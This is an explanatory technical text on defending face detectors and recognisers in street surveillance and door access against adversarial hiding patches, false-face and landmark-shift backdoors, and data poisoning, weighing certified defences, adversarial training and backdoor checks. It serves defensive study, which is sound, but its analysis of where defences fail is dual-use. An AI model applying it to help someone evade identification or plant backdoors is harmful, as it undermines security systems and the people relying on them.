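Running two detectors on every frame roughly doubles the computation for what may already be the most demanding step. To reduce this, the software could use the body check to find tracks without a face and run the second detector only on those. It would search only the area around the head, taken from the original frame before it was shrunk. Sixty false alarms an hour are too many for officers to follow up, but running the second detector on that many takes very little computation.

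Accepting a face when either detector reports it makes false-face attacks easier, because the attacker has to fool only one of them. Requiring both to agree blocks more false faces but lets an attacker hide by defeating either detector. An entry system can avoid this choice by keeping the door shut and calling staff whenever the detectors disagree. A street system that called staff for every disagreement would again have far too many alarms.

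Lowering the detection threshold takes less computation than adding a detector. If the network's output for "face" exceeds its output for "no face" by 5, an attacker has to reduce the difference by 5 to bring the detection score below a threshold of 0.5, but by 7.2 to bring it below 0.1. An attack that drives the score close to zero still succeeds. Mansfield's test with relaxed detection settings suggests that a lower threshold also recovers faces that are missed only because they are small or dark.

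### Training on attacked pictures

Developers can also show the detector hiding patterns during training and mark the faces behind them as faces. In its usual form, called adversarial training, the software searches for a harmful pattern *δ* at each step and then adjusts the detector's weights *θ* to reduce the error *L* that the pattern causes:

minimise over *θ* the average of: max over *δ* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*)

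Here *x* is a training picture, *y* its annotations and *f* the detector. The search makes training take several times as much computation, but the finished detector runs as fast as before.

However, the search never covers every possible pattern. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022) warn in *ObjectSeeker* that most defences against hiding patches have no formal guarantee, so a stronger attack designed with the defence in mind may defeat them. A retrained detector that resists earlier patches may therefore still fail against an attacker who has a copy of it.

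### Defences with a proof

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no pattern of a given size can hide a particular object in a particular picture, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. Researchers report the share of objects for which the proof succeeds.

The first such defence against hiding patches came from Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*. It runs an ordinary object detector next to a second network that only judges whether there is some object at each place in the picture. Each feature of the second network depends on a window of just 33 by 33 pixels, so a small patch can affect only the features whose windows touch it. In each direction, their number is at most

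⌈(*p* + *r* − 1) / *s*⌉

where *p* is the width of the patch, *r* the width of the window and *s* the distance between neighbouring windows. With a patch 32 pixels wide and windows 8 pixels apart, this gives 8, so the patch reaches at most 64 of the 2,304 features in a picture of 416 by 416 pixels. The software also sets negative evidence to zero, so the most a patch can do is erase the evidence in those 64 features. If the remaining evidence points strongly to an object where the ordinary detector has reported nothing, the system raises an alert.

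ObjectSeeker, by Xiang and colleagues, divides the picture with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines. For each line it blacks out first one side and then the other, which gives 120 masked pictures, and it runs an ordinary detector on all of them. Wherever the attacker's patch is, some of the masks cover it completely, and in those pictures the attacker has no influence. If the detector can recognise the object from what is left, ObjectSeeker reports it. It then merges the duplicate boxes in a way the attacker can't exploit.

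The table gives the share of objects that have a proof for one square patch covering 1% of the picture. The objects come from VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of objects. Both defences used the same two ordinary detectors. The ObjectSeeker figures are from the version that ignores the kind of object, which is the closer comparison.

| Where the patch is | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker |
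|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 31–33% | 62–71% |
| Near the object | 23–25% | 50–58% |
| On the object | 10–12% | 22–27% |

A patch worn on the face is on the object to be detected, so only the last row is relevant. Xiang and Mittal mention a patch over a person's face as a case where robust detection is extremely difficult. Even the better defence gives no guarantee for about three quarters of the objects. An object without a guarantee isn't necessarily easy to hide, since an attacker would still have to find a pattern that works. Neither team tested a face detector.

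The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because a detection counts if the reported box covers any part of the object. ObjectSeeker discards a box from a masked picture if more than 60% of it lies inside a box from the unmasked picture, which might be one that the attacker has planted. For a box *m* from a masked picture and the true box *g*, the proof guarantees that some reported box covers more than this share of the object:

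(0.6 · |*m*| − |*m* outside *g*|) / |*g*|

Suppose a face is 100 pixels square and a mask removes its lower half along with the patch. If the detector finds the upper half exactly, |*m*| is 5,000 and |*g*| is 10,000, so the guaranteed share is 30%. A box that covers 30% of a face may have no usable landmarks and may not give the recogniser a crop it can match. The patch also still covers part of the face, so a certified defence can ensure that a face is detected without ensuring that the person is identified.

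The small size of faces in street video is another obstacle. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a patch covering 1% of the picture is 144 pixels square, nine times the area of a face 48 pixels wide, so it could cover the whole face, and no defence can find a face that is entirely covered. Even for a much smaller patch, ObjectSeeker's vertical lines would be 62 pixels apart, so none might cross the face, and each left or right mask would then remove all of it or none of it. The software could instead run the defence on an enlarged picture of each head, but that would take 120 extra detector runs per head.

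Xiang and colleagues got ObjectSeeker to process each VOC picture in 40 milliseconds, fast enough for 25 frames a second, but they needed eight graphics chips and further optimisation. DetectorGuard needs much less computation. It takes about as long as an ordinary detector if the two networks run on separate chips, and about twice as long if they share one. Its drawback is false alerts, which it raised on 3.6% and 5.2% of the pictures without a patch when used with the two detectors in the table. At 25 frames a second, that would average about one false alert per second, though they would come in bursts because neighbouring frames are alike. Xiang and Mittal suggest running the defence on only some of the frames, which would reduce both false alerts and computing time.

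Both proofs assume a single patch. When Xiang and colleagues adapted ObjectSeeker to two patches of half the size, the share of objects with a proof fell to 5% when the patches were on the object. Covering two patches requires pairs of masks, and 120 masks form more than 7,000 pairs. Neither proof covers a lowered head or infrared light that washes out the whole face.

### Recognising people without a face

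A system could also try to identify people by their build or the way they walk. NIST left full-body recognition out of its 2017 video test. The US intelligence research agency IARPA later set up the BRIAR programme to identify people at long range and from high or airborne cameras, using body shape and gait as well as the face.

Gait recognition can only identify people whose gait has been enrolled, which is the first difficulty for a police watchlist. The South Wales watchlists consisted mostly of custody photographs, which do not show people walking and often show little of the body. The method suits a workplace better, because staff can walk past a camera when they enrol.

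Body recognition could still help a watchlist system by linking a person's appearances at different cameras. Grother and colleagues describe applications that only link images from two or more events, without identifying anyone. Suppose the first camera in a street records a man's body but not his face, and the second gets a good image of his face that matches the list. If the software can match his body across the two cameras, it can add the first sighting to the record. This adds little to a simple live search, because the face match would have raised the alert anyway. It is more useful after an alert, when officers want to follow someone who has since put on a hood.

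A wrong link can attach a wanted person's name to a bystander in a similar coat. The method also conflicts with British police forces' deletion rules, because the system has to keep body data on everyone who passes until they reach the next camera.

Recognition by body works only if a person detector first finds the body. An attacker would have to defeat both this detector and the face detector to avoid any record, which is harder than defeating one. But in a thick crowd, someone's face and gait may both be hidden.

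### One network for both steps

A single network could locate faces and produce their templates in one run, much as RetinaFace outputs boxes and landmarks together. Attackers would then have no separate detector to defeat, but a low face score could still prevent recognition, depending on how the system uses the score.

Some designs could use the detection score as a weight instead of a cut-off, multiplying it by the similarity to the best match on the watchlist. In the invented example, the man with his head lowered had a detection score of 0.45 and the lamp had 0.58. If the man's similarity to his own photograph is 0.8, his result is 0.36. If the lamp's highest similarity to anyone is 0.2, its result is 0.12. A threshold of 0.3 then accepts the man and rejects the lamp, which no threshold on the detection score alone could do because the lamp scored higher.

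This recovers weak detections, but it doesn't stop a strong hiding attack. If a pattern lowers the man's face score to 0.01, multiplying it by a good similarity of 0.8 gives only 0.008, so a low face score can still prevent recognition.

The system could ignore the face score and compare every template with the list. A low score would then no longer exclude anyone, but the system would again be comparing walls and pavement with the list. A matching threshold strict enough to suppress the resulting false matches would also reject many correct ones, so the system would still miss people, but during comparison instead of detection.

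Combining the steps may also make the system less secure. Both outputs of a combined network depend on the same early layers, so one pattern might spoil both more often than it did with the separate detector and recogniser that Singh and colleagues attacked. Le Roux and colleagues mention models with shared features but leave the effect of backdoors on them to future research.

A joint model is also harder to test. With separate detection and recognition stages, a tester can count how many people the system detected and how many of those it matched. If a joint model returns only a final list of matches, the tester can't tell whether it missed a face or found the face but matched it too weakly, unless its makers also report the face detection scores.

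### Checking data and models for backdoors

The safeguards so far depend on the detector having been trained without tampering. A backdoored detector performs normally on clean test pictures, so a buyer has to check the training data or compare the detector with another model.

Whoever has the training data can look for the altered annotations, such as misplaced landmarks or boxes around things that aren't faces. A developer could run an independent detector over the collection and have people inspect the pictures where it disagrees with the annotations. Checking a random sample by eye alone works only if poisoned pictures are common. A sample of 100 would contain at least one poisoned picture 99.4% of the time if one picture in 20 were poisoned, but only about 5% of the time if one in 2,000 were.

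The best-tested countermeasure protects the recogniser rather than the detector. Le Roux and colleagues noticed that a recogniser usually learns a trigger faster than it learns real faces. Their method, Early Identity Pruning, therefore finds the person in the training data whom the network learns to recognise fastest and removes that person's pictures. It does this ten times, once every 500 training batches (the small groups of pictures the network learns from). In tests on five recogniser designs, it removed the poisoned identity early, and the network then unlearned the backdoor. It also removed nine innocent identities out of thousands, but the recognisers remained as accurate as normally trained ones.

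This method can't be applied directly to a face detector, which learns where faces are and has no identities to remove. A similar method might look for groups of pictures that the detector learns suspiciously fast, but it would need its own test. The original method also requires control over training, so it doesn't help a buyer who receives a finished model.

For recognisers, Le Roux and colleagues also recommend large training sets with many people and a limit on the number of pictures of each. They found that the network no longer learned the backdoor when poisoned pictures were so rare that it could forget the trigger between one and the next. A limit per person keeps an attacker from placing many poisoned pictures under one name. For detectors, their study of complete systems only refers to their earlier paper, *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection*, which offers mitigations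 for false-face and landmark-shift backdoors.

Another approach, which Le Roux and colleagues call model pairing, runs several models in parallel and compares their outputs. Unnervik and colleagues demonstrated it for recognisers with a backdoor that makes one particular person match another. The approach requires at least one model known to be clean, and running the extra models takes more computing power.

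The same idea seems well suited to landmarks. For three of the four landmark-shift backdoors in the pipeline that Le Roux and colleagues report in detail, the average distance from MTCNN's landmarks was about 14 or 15 without the trigger and between 126 and 150 with it. The fourth reached only 20, but it also produced few false matches, with a survival rate of 7.8%. A system that compared two sets of landmarks could probably notice the three effective backdoors. These are averages, so we can't tell from them how many honest faces such a check would reject. Profile views and sunglasses would cause some disagreement, because detectors have to estimate hidden landmarks.

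A second detector could also reveal a false face if it finds no face in the same place. It has to come from a different source and be trained on different data, or it may contain the same backdoor.

Checking the quality of the crop is less promising. Le Roux and colleagues added a face-quality check before the liveness check and tested it with three backdoored recognisers. The check accepted 70% to 90% of the faces with triggers, and the attacks' survival rates were still 30% to 51%. A badly tilted crop from a landmark-shift attack might score worse than these faces, but they didn't report that combination.

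For access control, these attacks may be simplest to stop at enrolment, since they depend on an accomplice who enrols with the trigger. A member of staff who takes the enrolment photograph can insist on a bare face and check the aligned crop before the system stores the template. An attacker who arrives later with the trigger then has no matching template. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that future research should also look for ways to identify poisoned templates that are already enrolled, which would help at doors where people have enrolled without supervision.
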